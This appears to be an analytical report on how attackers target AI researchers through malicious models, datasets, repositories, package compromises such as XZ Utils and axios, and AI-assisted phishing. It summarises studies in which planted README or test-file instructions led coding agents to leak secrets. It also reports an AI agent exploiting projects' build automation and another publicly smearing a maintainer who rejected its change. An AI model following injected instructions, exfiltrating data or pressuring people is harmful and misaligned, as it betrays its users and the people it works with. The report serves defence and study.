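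The new default also covers only files that a researcher loads through PyTorch. Of the 41 malicious models Ali and Case found, nine were in PyTorch formats. Nineteen were plain pickle files, and most of the others were in formats for other Python tools, which have their own loading functions. In 19 of the 41, the harmful code ran only when someone used the model, so a model that loads without a problem may still be dangerous.

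Other platforms have added a confirmation step before they run a stranger's code. Since version 2.11, PyTorch's function for fetching models from GitHub has asked for confirmation if the repository is not on the user's trusted list. In 2026 npm began requiring approval for the scripts that packages run during installation, and by default it no longer installs packages from arbitrary web addresses. These prompts help people who did not know that code was about to run, but they help less when a researcher has promised a new collaborator to test the project by the evening and must approve the script to do so.

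GitHub also changed Dependabot, its tool for keeping a project's packages up to date, to wait until a release is three days old before proposing it, unless it is a security fix. The delay gives scanners time to catch a bad release, but it would not have stopped the 2023 attackers, because their targets installed the new packages by hand.

### Has anyone sent a malicious dataset?

There seems to be no public case of someone sending a malicious dataset to a researcher at an AI developer for review. The nearest documented abuse involved the dataset previews on Hugging Face's website, some of which required running the dataset's loading script. Hugging Face's forum post *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution* explains that staff turned off the previews for datasets with scripts because some people were abusing them.

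Hugging Face later removed loading scripts from its datasets library in version 4.0.0, so old datasets that rely on them now produce an error. In a forum thread, *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user got this error with a common language dataset and was advised to load a converted copy without a script or go back to version 3.6.0 or earlier. Going back makes old datasets work again, and would also make a malicious one work. A stranger who sent a dataset with a loading script could suggest going back to an older version without seeming odd.

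Datasets in plain table formats, such as CSV or Parquet, contain no loading program. Researchers also share data in pickle files and in the array format of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Four of the 41 malicious files on Hugging Face were in NumPy formats. NumPy runs pickle instructions only if the user allows it, so a sender who asks for this to load a simple array of numbers should explain why.

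A researcher who loads a malicious dataset may never notice anything wrong, so an attempt could go unreported. But attackers also have little need to use the dataset itself, because a new dataset usually comes with a repository of code for processing it. The campaigns of 2021, 2023 and 2026 all used code.

### When a coding agent looks at the repository

Researchers can ask a coding agent, an AI system that reads files and runs commands, to review a repository first. The agent may run the same installation scripts and tests that would have harmed the researcher. It can also follow instructions that an attacker has planted in the repository's text, an attack called indirect prompt injection. This works because a language model receives its user's request and the repository's contents as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish which parts are instructions.

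In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) took 500 real README files, the pages that explain how to install and use a project, and added instructions for copying a private file to an outsider, worded like ordinary setup advice. In the condition where the attack worked best, a commercial AI agent with access to the computer sent the file in 85 per cent of attempts. In a separate test, none of the 15 people noticed the planted instructions. The group was small, but the result suggests that reading the README first is not a dependable check.

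In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that run harmful code rather than follow harmful text. They took 20 real repositories and added code to their configuration or test files to send a secret to an outside server. They gave ordinary tasks to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in 1,920 isolated runs. The agent leaked the secret in 45.5 per cent of runs when asked to run the project's tests, 24.9 per cent when asked to install the project, 14.8 per cent when asked to add a feature and 8.6 per cent when asked to fix a bug. The last two rates are probably lower because those tasks involve more reading and less running of existing code.

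Zhu and colleagues also gave the agent written security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. The agent then warned its user more often, but attacks did not clearly succeed less often, often because the warning came after the code had run. Adding "be careful" to the request therefore probably won't protect a researcher much. Neither study tested an agent that could only read. Such an agent, unable to run commands or use the internet, could not have sent the secret anywhere, but planted text might still have distorted its summary of the project.

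Attackers have started to plant such instructions outside the laboratory, but rarely. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from the year to September 2026, for text that an agent receives but people cannot see on the page. They found 43 attacks. In one, an apparently ordinary bug report to Google's coding tool Gemini CLI contained hidden instructions for the project's own agent to copy an access token to a place where it might leak. They did not establish whether any of the attacks worked at the time. When they replayed them offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 per cent.

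README files are more relevant to someone reviewing a stranger's repository, because the stranger writes them and the reviewer's agent reads them. Nakibly and Babo checked the README files of the two million most-starred repositories and found attacks in four, two of which were renamed copies of the other two. A repository that an attacker made for one researcher would have few stars and might be private, so this search would have missed it. The search also covered only hidden text, whereas Kao and colleagues planted instructions that were meant to look like part of the visible setup guide.

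## How do attackers use code contributions and approaches to open-source maintainers?

Attackers can reach researchers without contacting them by putting malware into a popular package that researchers install themselves. Some earn a maintainer's trust by contributing good code. Others submit a pull request that the project's build automation handles unsafely, or get a maintainer to run malware during a video call. In 2026, two such attacks reached OpenAI, one that began with a pull request and one that began with a video call. The evidence for these attacks is unusually detailed because open-source projects discuss and change their code in public and often publish post-mortems.

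### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. Cox (2024) found in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* that the patches that followed seem fine even in retrospect. Tan eventually wrote more than 500 patches across several GitHub projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025).

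In April 2022, someone using the name Jigar Kumar began complaining on the XZ Utils mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long. In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Lasse Collin, the maintainer, apologised and later explained that he had long-term mental health issues and that the project was a hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and asked why Collin didn't hand over part of the work. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else online, even in data breaches, so the people complaining were probably fake identities.

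On 19 May, before most of the complaints arrived, Collin told Ens that Tan might get a bigger role. The pressure may only have hurried a decision that Tan's helpfulness had prompted. By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer.

By December 2022 Tan could change the code directly. Tan published a release in March 2023, arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing service, and later took control of the project's website. A new maintainer might do any of this to help, but these steps also meant that Tan would be among the first to hear if somebody found a problem.

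In February 2024 Tan hid the backdoor in compressed files that were supposedly for testing. A compression library needs such files, and nobody can read them as source code. The release package also contained an altered build script that was not in the public repository. The script extracted the hidden code and built it into the library. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads this library, and the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on those machines without logging in.

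The attacker still needed Linux distributions to adopt the new version. Tan emailed a Fedora developer about updating, and "Hans Jansen", who had earlier contributed code that the backdoor relied on, asked Debian to update too. More accounts with no other online presence supported the request.

Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor because remote logins on his test system were using too much processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reported that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He might have had no reason to look if the backdoor had been faster. He traced both problems to XZ and posted a public warning on 29 March. By then, the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux.

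Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Fisher and O'Donnell-Welch considered this perhaps the biggest open question (*3 Things We Still Don't Know About the XZ Backdoor*). The name may belong to one person or a team. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) lists the contributor of the code that the backdoor relied on separately from the main attacker, but one person could have used both accounts.

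Tan's working hours are poor evidence of location. On the Openwall (2024) mailing list, one participant calculated that Tan's busiest period began at 9 a.m. in a time zone covering mainly Atlantic islands and parts of eastern South America, which seemed an unlikely base. Another replied that changing a computer's time zone is much easier than faking working hours. The Intercept (2024) described the operation as sophisticated and meticulous. Many specialists suspect a government because of the patience and skill involved, but those qualities don't identify a particular one.

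An AI developer would have received this backdoor through routine updates to its Linux servers, without any researcher choosing to install it. The attack seems too slow and too broad to have been aimed specifically at AI companies. It would have suited an attacker who wanted access to many organisations and could decide later which ones to exploit.

### The Ultralytics pull request

Ultralytics is a popular Python package for computer vision that researchers use to detect objects in images. In December 2024, attackers got malware into its official releases through pull requests that no maintainer had accepted.

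Many projects run programs on each new pull request to test the code, tidy its formatting or add labels. GitHub normally gives these programs few permissions when the request comes from a stranger. A project can instead run them with its own permissions so that they can, for example, post comments. This is safe only if the programs never execute anything the stranger wrote.

Ultralytics' automation inserted the name of the contributor's branch, which the contributor chooses, into a command. The attackers put their own command in a branch name, and the automation ran it. The general error was to treat an outsider's text as instructions and run it with the project's permissions. A maintainer who carefully read every proposed line of code could still have missed the attack, because the command was in the branch name and ran before anyone had to review the contribution.

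The attackers then tampered with the cache, a store of files that the automation keeps to speed up later builds. When the project next published a release, its own trusted process included the malware, even though the source code on GitHub looked clean. The maintainers published a replacement, but it contained the same malware because they had not yet found the cause. Days later, the attackers released two more malicious versions using a publishing token that the project had not revoked.

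The first two versions installed a cryptocurrency miner. Users noticed quickly because mining takes a lot of processing power. Malware that copied a few credentials and stopped would have been harder to notice.

The attackers relied on the convention that strangers may submit changes, and on a mistake that a security researcher had reported to Ultralytics that August, so they did not have to deceive anyone. The project had fixed the mistake, but a later change brought it back.

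TanStack's maintainers described a similar attack in their May 2026 post-mortem. The attack began with a pull request and a tampered cache, and produced the malicious packages that reached two OpenAI employees' devices.

### Video calls with maintainers

In March 2026, attackers took over axios, a JavaScript package for sending web requests. Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* reports that the affected packages had more than 100 million weekly downloads. The lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, published an account of how it happened, and Solar Designer (2026) copied parts of it to a security mailing list in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*.

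About two weeks before the malicious release, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman and invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding. The workspace had channels where people shared the company's LinkedIn posts, and profiles of supposed employees and other open-source maintainers. Looking up the company would have confirmed that it existed, and the other maintainers' profiles suggested that they had already accepted the invitation.

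The attackers then scheduled a meeting on Microsoft Teams, which several people appeared to join. Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, assuming it was related to Teams, but it was a remote access trojan that gave the attackers his npm credentials.

They published the first malicious version of axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. Outsiders noticed within about 40 minutes and reported it on GitHub, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, told the community about the deletions and contacted npm. According to Datadog Security Labs, he could not revoke the stolen account's access because it had more permissions than his own. npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15. A project can reduce this problem by giving at least two trusted people the power to revoke each other's access,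 though each of them then becomes a more valuable target.

The Hacker News identifies the attackers as UNC1069, a North Korean group that Techzine describes as financially motivated. The FBI's alert of 12 November, *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), also lists UNC1069 as one of the hackers' names and attributes more than $400 million in cryptocurrency thefts over 18 months to them. The hackers secretly record victims' webcams, take over their messaging accounts, and play the recordings in fake meetings with the victims' contacts. The FBI mentions a JavaScript library, almost certainly axios, and says its maintainer recognised at least one person on the call. Seeing a colleague's face on a call is therefore weak evidence that the colleague is there. It would be harder to use a recording to answer a live question about something only the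 two colleagues know.

Help Net Security reports that the security company Socket found many more targets of the same campaign, particularly among maintainers of Node.js software. On 7 April, *Potential Malicious Campaign Underway Targeting Open Source Developers via Slack* (Robinson, 2026) warned of further attempts through Slack communities. A personal blog, monkfrom.earth, describes a maintainer who was invited to a podcast, followed by a week of preparations, though a blog is weaker evidence than a post-mortem.

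*Be alert* (Harvey, 2026), the Rust Project's 17 September warning about newly invented companies, describes a campaign against project members and owners of popular crates (Rust packages). The attackers arrange a video call about a job, project or contract. During the call, they ask the target to install something, such as a supposedly missing audio component, or to run a command they have placed on the clipboard. Harvey advised maintainers to set up calls themselves, on a platform they already use.

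Maintainers routinely get such calls. Many are unpaid, so an offer of contract work or funding may be the first their project has received. Attackers can also vary the pretext, since a maintainer who isn't looking for a job may still want a collaborator.

Harvey did not attribute the campaign to anyone or report how many people it reached. Kovacs (2026), in *Rust Team Members and Popular Crate Owners Targeted via Video Calls*, found that the techniques match those of North Korea, which also runs the fake job interviews known as Contagious Interview. But newspapers have described the method in detail, so other groups can copy it.

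### What happened to arrayref

Four weeks before that warning, on 20 August 2026, attackers published malicious versions of arrayref and two other Rust crates from their maintainer's account. The new arrayref depended on a crate called proc-macro1, which downloaded malware when somebody built the software. According to Wiz, arrayref had never depended on another package in its ten-year history. The name proc-macro1 imitated proc-macro2, a popular, legitimate crate, and its publisher used the name dtolney, which differs by one letter from a well-known Rust developer's.

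The attackers also marked arrayref's recent good versions as withdrawn, which steered new installations towards the compromised one. Goregaokar (2026) reported in *Supply chain attack on arrayref* that the compromised version stayed online for 86 minutes. It was downloaded 2,285 times in that period, less than 10 per cent of the crate's traffic, according to RustSec's *arrayref 0.3.10 was removed from crates.io due to a malicious dependency* (2026). Most users had lockfiles, which record the exact versions a project uses, so their computers kept fetching an older version.

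How the attackers got into the account is unclear. Goregaokar wrote only that they had probably compromised the maintainer's computer or credentials. Zorz reported that arrayref was compromised in the same style of attack as the later video calls, and Arghire (2026), in *Rust Supply Chain Attack Linked to North Korean Hackers*, attributed the attack to North Korean hackers. A video call is a plausible explanation, but the Rust Project has not confirmed it. The maintainer could also have typed a password into a fake login page. In September 2025, Rust Blog's *crates.io phishing campaign* (2025) warned of emails that claimed a security breach and asked crate owners to sign in, which takes much less effort than staging a company.

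### How the malware reaches AI developers

Installing one package usually installs dozens of others that it depends on, and a researcher may never have heard of most of them. Build automation installs them too, often without anyone watching. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that the axios attack had reached it this way, when the automation it used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version. The company thought the attackers probably had not obtained its signing certificate, but replaced it as a precaution. None of its employees had to talk to the attackers, so training them to recognise false invitations would not have helped.

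Rust packages reach researchers less directly. Some common machine-learning tools, including the safetensors library, contain compiled Rust code, but most researchers download a prebuilt version. The malicious crate ran during the build, so it would have endangered the people and servers that prepare releases before it endangered users. No one has reported that a machine-learning package used the bad version of arrayref.

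Most attacks on packages that machine-learning developers use more directly have not begun by deceiving a maintainer. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, which gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models. The project traced the theft of its publishing credentials to Trivy, a security scanner in its build automation that attackers had already compromised. The closest case that began with deception involved num2words, a small Python package that turns numbers into words and is useful for preparing text for speech models. In July 2025, phishing emails led its maintainer to a fake sign-in page for PyPI, the Python package registry, and the attackers then published malicious versions of the package.

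| Package | How the attackers got in | Did they deceive a person first? |
|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2021–2024 | Became a maintainer | Yes, for more than two years |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Pull request that automation mishandled | No |
| num2words, July 2025 | False sign-in page | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Credentials stolen through a compromised scanner | None reported |
| axios, March 2026 | Malware installed during a video call | Yes |
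| TanStack, May 2026 | Pull request that automation mishandled | No |
| arrayref, August 2026 | Maintainer's computer or credentials | Unconfirmed |

There seems to be no public case of someone spending months winning the trust of a machine-learning package's maintainer. Attackers may not have needed to, because known weaknesses in build automation gave them access within days. It may also be happening now, unnoticed.

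### AI-written pull requests and tired reviewers

Jia Tan exploited a maintainer who had too little time. AI coding tools have given many maintainers more to review, because strangers can now produce plausible changes in minutes and someone on the project still has to check each one.

Some of the best figures concern security reports rather than pull requests. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, estimated that about 20 per cent of the reports his project received were low-quality AI output, and that only about 5 per cent of the year's reports had identified a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours. He ended the project's payments for reports in January 2026. By April he was getting fewer bad reports but, because AI tools had improved, many more good ones, and the work still took him hours a day.

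Maintainers describe a similar problem with pull requests. In January 2026, the maintainers of the drawing tool tldraw began automatically closing outsiders' pull requests. The next month Rémi Verschelde, a maintainer of the game engine Godot, called the flow of poor AI-written contributions draining and demoralising. These examples come from projects that had reached their limit, so they don't show how much review time has risen on average. A maintainer can reject a sloppy change at a glance, but a polished one with a subtle mistake may take longer to review than it would have taken to write.

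The Rust Foundation has focused its security work mostly on the package registry and the Rust Project's own systems. In *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem*, it acknowledges that the threats have since expanded and that maintainers need a wider range of help.

An attacker could take advantage of an overloaded reviewer, but there seems to be no public case of someone using a flood of AI-written pull requests to get a harmful change accepted. Three incidents from February 2026 come close in different ways.

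An account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous AI agent, opened pull requests against several large projects to exploit their build automation. The security company StepSecurity reported that the account got its code to run in some of them. One target was Trivy, the scanner that attackers later used to reach LiteLLM. This is good evidence that attackers use AI to submit harmful pull requests, but the account exploited the same weakness that Ultralytics had, and the reviewers' workload made no difference.

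Socket described another AI agent, operating under the name Kai Gritun, that opened about a hundred pull requests in as many repositories within two weeks. Several projects accepted its changes, which appeared harmless, and it then emailed developers to offer paid services. Its motive seems to have been commercial, but an attacker could use the same method to give a persona a long list of accepted contributions without spending two years on it. A project can respond by giving less weight to the number of contributions and more to whether someone it trusts knows the contributor, though this makes it harder for good newcomers to get started.

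The third incident involved pressure on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library that many researchers use to draw charts. After Scott Shambaugh closed an AI agent's pull request, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh did not give in, and there was no sign that the proposed change was malicious. But an attacker with a few such agents could complain to many maintainers at once, without having to write the complaints as the false bystanders in the XZ case did.

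### Why projects still accept strangers' code

Freund could trace the XZ backdoor because he had access to the source code, the release packages and the history of changes. With a closed program, he could have reported the slow logins to the company that made it and waited for a response. Tan had explained away earlier warning signs to other developers. Similarly, if a company's trusted employee had planted the backdoor, the company might have told Freund that the slow logins were caused by a harmless bug.

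The backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks even though the project's code was public. The script that activated it existed only in the release packages, which fewer people read. Openness still helped, because someone with no position in the project was curious enough to investigate and could inspect the code. Projects can make such discoveries more likely by building releases directly from the public repository, so that outsiders can examine the same files that users receive.

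An ordinary pull request might also have stopped the attack. On 29 February 2024, an outside contributor proposed that systemd, a core part of many Linux systems, load the XZ library only when needed. He wanted to reduce dependencies and apparently knew nothing about the backdoor. His change would have cut the connection between the library and the login program, and the project accepted it within days. Cox notes speculation that the prospect of this change made the attacker hurry, which may have contributed to the mistakes that Freund noticed.

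Outsiders were also the first to report the malicious versions of axios and arrayref. According to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), most of Jia Tan's legitimate-seeming contributions are still in the XZ source code because they were useful. A project that closes itself to strangers keeps out attackers like Tan, but also turns away people who could share the maintainer's work. Collin accepted Tan's help partly because he had so little help from anyone else.

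## Has generative AI made these approaches more effective?

Generative AI has made tailored phishing much cheaper, and AI-written emails that mention a person's work get more clicks than generic ones. It is less clear that they are more persuasive than a skilled human's emails. In the largest field experiment, published in 2026, a human expert's emails had more than twice the click rate of the AI's. No experiment has measured how often AI-written messages compromise machine-learning researchers.

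### What a language model could do at each stage

Reconnaissance is slow mainly because someone has to read the researcher's papers and code and go through their talks. A language model can do this in minutes, list the co-authors and pick out a question that a paper left open. It can also write the first message in the language of the field, so an attacker who has never trained a model can still ask a sensible question about a training run.

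While an attacker is building rapport, a model can reply promptly in many languages and keep track of what each target has said, which would let one operator run many conversations. The false Dr Lindqvist needed three weeks and enough mathematics to find a slip in Mara's proof. An attacker with a good model might still need the three weeks, but not the mathematical knowledge.

The model can then fit the request to the conversation. If the target asks for a video call first, a swapped face or cloned voice could support the persona. AI can also write malware or carry out parts of the intrusion, but the target usually still has to sign in or run something.

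### Experiments with AI-written emails

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed 101 people they had recruited around universities. The participants expected targeted marketing and did not know the researchers would record their clicks. Adapted spam had a click rate of 12 per cent. The rate was 54 per cent both for an email by human experts and for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself. When a person checked the AI's work, the rate was 56 per cent.

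Each group had only about 25 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts. The experts also sent a single email to their whole group, offering places on interdisciplinary research projects. The AI's individual emails matched this good general invitation, but an expert writing to one chosen person might have done better. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same participants and click rates, so it does not count as a second experiment.

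The saving in labour was clearer. Doing the tool's work by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes on each of four targets. The tool did it for roughly four cents, and 88 per cent of its profiles were accurate and useful.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested a similar method on a much larger group as part of routine phishing training at a German university with 7,741 employees, including researchers. Their program searched the web for each email address, summarised what it found, chose a suitable persona and wrote an email. Most emails had university themes, such as conference invitations, requests to collaborate and seminar announcements.

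These emails had a click rate of 10.0 per cent. The rate for generic phishing was about 4 per cent, whether a person or a model had written it. A senior security researcher also wrote to 100 randomly chosen employees, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Of the 99 emails that arrived, 24 got a click.

The AI emails cost about three cents each. At these click rates, an attacker who wanted 100 clicks would need about 1,000 AI emails, which would cost $30, or 413 human-written ones, which would take 48 hours to write. The AI emails are far cheaper, but 1,000 recipients are more likely than 413 to include somebody who reports the email.

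The experiment probably understates what an attacker could now achieve with AI. The university had told staff that a phishing exercise was coming. The researchers also used small models that ran on a single graphics card, and in a brief trial ChatGPT produced better profiles. The human expert's lead may therefore have shrunk. But the university let the emails past its spam filter, which a real attacker could not arrange. This may not have mattered much, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

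### Do detailed public records make researchers easier to deceive?

Machine-learning researchers publish an unusual amount about their work, but nobody seems to have measured whether their papers and code make them easier to phish. The closest evidence suggests that more information does not always help the attacker. Czybik and colleagues grouped employees by the length of the profile their program had built about each person. The click rate was 12.7 per cent for people with short profiles, 12.1 per cent for medium ones and 6.3 per cent for long ones.

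The researchers found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and used fewer specific details. People with long profiles may also be warier, since they probably get more unsolicited email. The result offers machine-learning researchers little reassurance, because the program read only the first five search results and did not look for papers or repositories, and a stronger model might make better use of a long record.

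The kind of detail in a phishing email also affects how people respond to it. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate phishing emails that GPT-4o had personalised to them at four levels of detail. The lowest level mentioned only the workplace, and the highest added a colleague's name and a shared project. Each step up raised the average rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds of workers saying they would click by 28 per cent, roughly doubling those odds from the lowest level to the highest.

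An attacker can find the details used at the study's highest level in a paper's author list. But the study's participants had supplied the facts about themselves, and they grew suspicious when a detail was wrong or did not fit how they worked. An attacker relying on a two-year-old paper may mention a co-author who has since left the project. The participants also knew that every email was fake, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would do in a busy inbox.

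Researchers often settle for ratings like these because deceiving real people with their own personal details raises ethical problems. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which studied emails built from social media posts, gives this as a reason for measuring suspicion instead of clicks.

### Can AI build rapport?

The best experiment on longer conversations comes from research on romance scams. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, believing both were human. One was an AI agent that added typing delays and small mistakes. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of the 22 people who finished, and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent.

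Installing an app is much closer to a compromise than clicking on a link, so this is the strongest sign that AI could help an attacker build rapport. The study was small, though, and ten other people dropped out. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, so they were probably less skilled and less motivated than real scammers. The AI and human partners also recommended different apps, one for puzzles and the other for productivity, which could explain some of the gap.

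A few volunteers briefly doubted that the AI was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. An AI posing as a postdoc would raise less suspicion this way, because a target expects a postdoc to be knowledgeable.

Other studies use models instead of people as targets. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) analysed 18,648 conversations in which one model tried to scam another. Such simulations can help compare tactics and defences, but we cannot infer from a model's response whether a tired researcher would open a malicious file.

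### What a click does and does not show

In both email experiments, the link led to a harmless page. A real victim of TA419, the group that impersonated AI policy experts, would still have had to sign in, and a victim of a fake coding test would have had to run the project. Heiding and colleagues left these later steps to future work. They found no credible figure for how often a click leads to money, so they estimated an attacker's profits using sales rates from marketing of 0.6 to 7.9 per cent.

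A click can occasionally be enough to compromise a computer, as it apparently was for the security researchers who visited a North Korean group's blog in 2021. A low success rate may also be enough for an attacker who needs to fool only one employee to get into a company.

Click rates are an even poorer measure of approaches that begin without a link, such as TA419's, which first needed a reply. Most professors replied to the invented students in Milkman and colleagues' study, long before language models could write such emails. AI therefore has limited room to raise reply rates, but it could make more difference in the weeks of correspondence that follow.

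### How attackers have used chat models

OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as SweetSpecter, the group that emailed malware to OpenAI staff in 2024. The attackers used the accounts to request variations on a job recruitment message they supplied, and themes that would interest government employees. OpenAI judged that its models gave the group no new capabilities. It did not report that SweetSpecter had used ChatGPT to write the emails to its staff.

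OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a later case, closer to research life, in which accounts with apparent links to Chinese intelligence interests had American universities and think tanks among their targets. The users typically asked for a short, polite email from an academic, industry or conference persona, then adjusted the tone or added a reference to an institution. They often left implausible contact details in the signature. OpenAI again saw no novel capability, only "incremental efficiency". The users also explored using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to extract targets from web pages and write something to interest each one, much as Czybik's program did. OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead.

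Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similar work on personas. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini, Google's AI model, a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get a response. UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as recruiters, used Gemini to research job roles and salaries at security and defence companies. Google warns of "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a long conversation, but neither example describes this. The February report found no breakthrough capability.

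In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were using models to map large companies' departments and outside partners, and that one attacker had tried to identify the exact computer a valuable target used. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* covers further findings, including that a Chinese group profiled targets and used models to draft and translate its lures.

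Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that is harder to call incremental, in which a Russian espionage group automated much of its phishing. AI gathered target lists from public sources, set up web domains, sent the emails and monitored for successful compromises. The operators stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. The group took mail from at least eight organisations through device-code phishing.

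This is good evidence that AI can do most of the work in a successful campaign. It is weaker evidence that AI wrote better pretexts, because Anthropic does not compare the emails with ones written by people. The targets were mostly Ukrainian and European officials and drone companies. According to Anthropic, Microsoft had already described in July 2026 part of the operation, which delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi.

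OpenAI and Anthropic are assessing misuse of their own products. OpenAI has a reason to play down what attackers gained, while Anthropic says it chose especially notable cases. Neither company can see what attackers do with another company's model or with a model the attackers run themselves.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. During that period, AI-assisted phishing declined by 8.6 per cent, while use of AI to find accounts inside compromised networks rose, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. Attackers may have moved their phishing to other models, or Anthropic may have become better at catching other kinds of misuse.

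### Faces and voices on calls

The clearest evidence of face-swapping on video calls also comes from romance scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, based on interviews with 34 insiders, found that scammers routinely used short face-swapped video calls to convince targets that the persona was real. A quick call to check a stranger's identity may therefore give false reassurance.

The scammers still left the final request for money to their most skilled people, because that step required improvisation. They also found it cheaper to use trafficked workers than to pay for an AI service to run whole conversations. But a spy pursuing one engineer could afford to use both a skilled person and a model.

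An attacker may not need to generate a face, since the hackers linked to the axios attack use secret recordings of real people. There is less evidence on voices. Google reports that a pro-Russian propaganda campaign probably cloned journalists' voices, but for published videos rather than live conversations. None of the known approaches to AI company staff involved a confirmed synthetic face or voice.

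### Cheaper, or more convincing?

Google Threat Intelligence Group writes that AI can largely erase familiar warning signs such as poor grammar. Phishing Tackle, a phishing-training company, used the German experiment to argue that the cost of tailoring messages had "quietly disappeared" as an obstacle. Google and Phishing Tackle both sell protection against the threat they describe. The experiment supports the claim about cost, but it also showed that seven minutes of a human expert's time more than doubled the click rate.

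Poor grammar was never a good warning sign in machine learning, where many genuine correspondents write in their second or third language. The impostors who approached Israeli professors and American think tanks gave themselves away by being careless with names and reused text. AI could prevent some of these mistakes, though the signatures OpenAI saw suggest careless users will make new ones. Better prose also can't hide an unfamiliar address, and the sender was the most common reason for suspicion in Heiding's experiment.

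The most successful deceptions also depended on things a chat model can't easily provide. The attackers who wrote to Taiwanese chip companies had real university email accounts, and Jia Tan had won the XZ Utils maintainer's trust before ChatGPT existed. AI agents can now build a record of contributions much faster, but a plausible history does not guarantee attention. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes propagandists who used ChatGPT and planned trustworthy, long-lived personas, but most of their posts got little or no response.

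A group like TA419 can write to a few chosen people by hand in little time, so it would gain little from producing emails faster, although a model might help it sound more like an expert. AI probably increases the risk more for people whom attackers used to ignore. If tailoring a message takes half an hour, an attacker may write only to a paper's best-known author. If a model can do it for a few cents, the attacker can write to every author, including an intern who has access to the same shared folders.

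## Which defences work, and what do they cost research?

Defences work best when they apply to every risky request, such as a request to run code or sign in, no matter who makes it. Judging whether a message looks suspicious works less well, because genuine approaches far outnumber malicious ones and capable attackers write like real researchers. Most of the checks below take a researcher a few minutes. The heavier burdens fall on volunteer maintainers and on outsiders whom nobody can vouch for.

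### Why spotting bad messages is a weak defence

Suppose a researcher gets 200 unsolicited messages a year, one of them malicious. She reads carefully enough to flag 90 per cent of malicious messages and only 5 per cent of genuine ones. On average, she raises 0.9 correct alarms and about 10 false ones a year, so only about 8 per cent of her alarms are right. For half of them to be right, she could wrongly flag no more than one genuine message in about 220.

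The numbers are invented, but any reader has this problem when attacks are rare. She will soon notice that nearly all her alarms are false, and she still has a one-in-ten chance of missing the real attack.

Suppose that 20 of the 200 approaches lead to a request to run something, sign in through a link or install something for a call. Checking all 20, at 15 minutes each, would take her five hours a year. That is more checks than she would make by following her suspicions, but she doesn't have to judge anyone's character, and an attacker can't avoid a check by writing more convincingly. The rule misses attackers who only want answers to their questions, because they never make such a request.

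Real lists of suspects have the same weakness. Okta, which sells sign-in software, began a study with 40,000 identities flagged as North Korean. At least half were false positives, according to iTnews' *Fake IT worker threat spreads outside tech sector in Australia*, so an employer that rejected everyone on the list would have turned away many honest applicants. A few hundred confirmed identities accounted for roughly 25,000 job interviews over eight years.

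*Anatomy of a Failed (Nation-State?) Attack* (2026), a first-hand account by a maintainer of Rust packages, illustrates how few warning signs a good pretext gives. Someone posing as a venture capitalist offered the maintainer advisory work with two start-ups. The LinkedIn profile, the companies' websites and the video call all seemed plausible. The maintainer then received a "test" in a repository, with instructions to run its checks and builds before submitting. Those steps would have started a remote access trojan.

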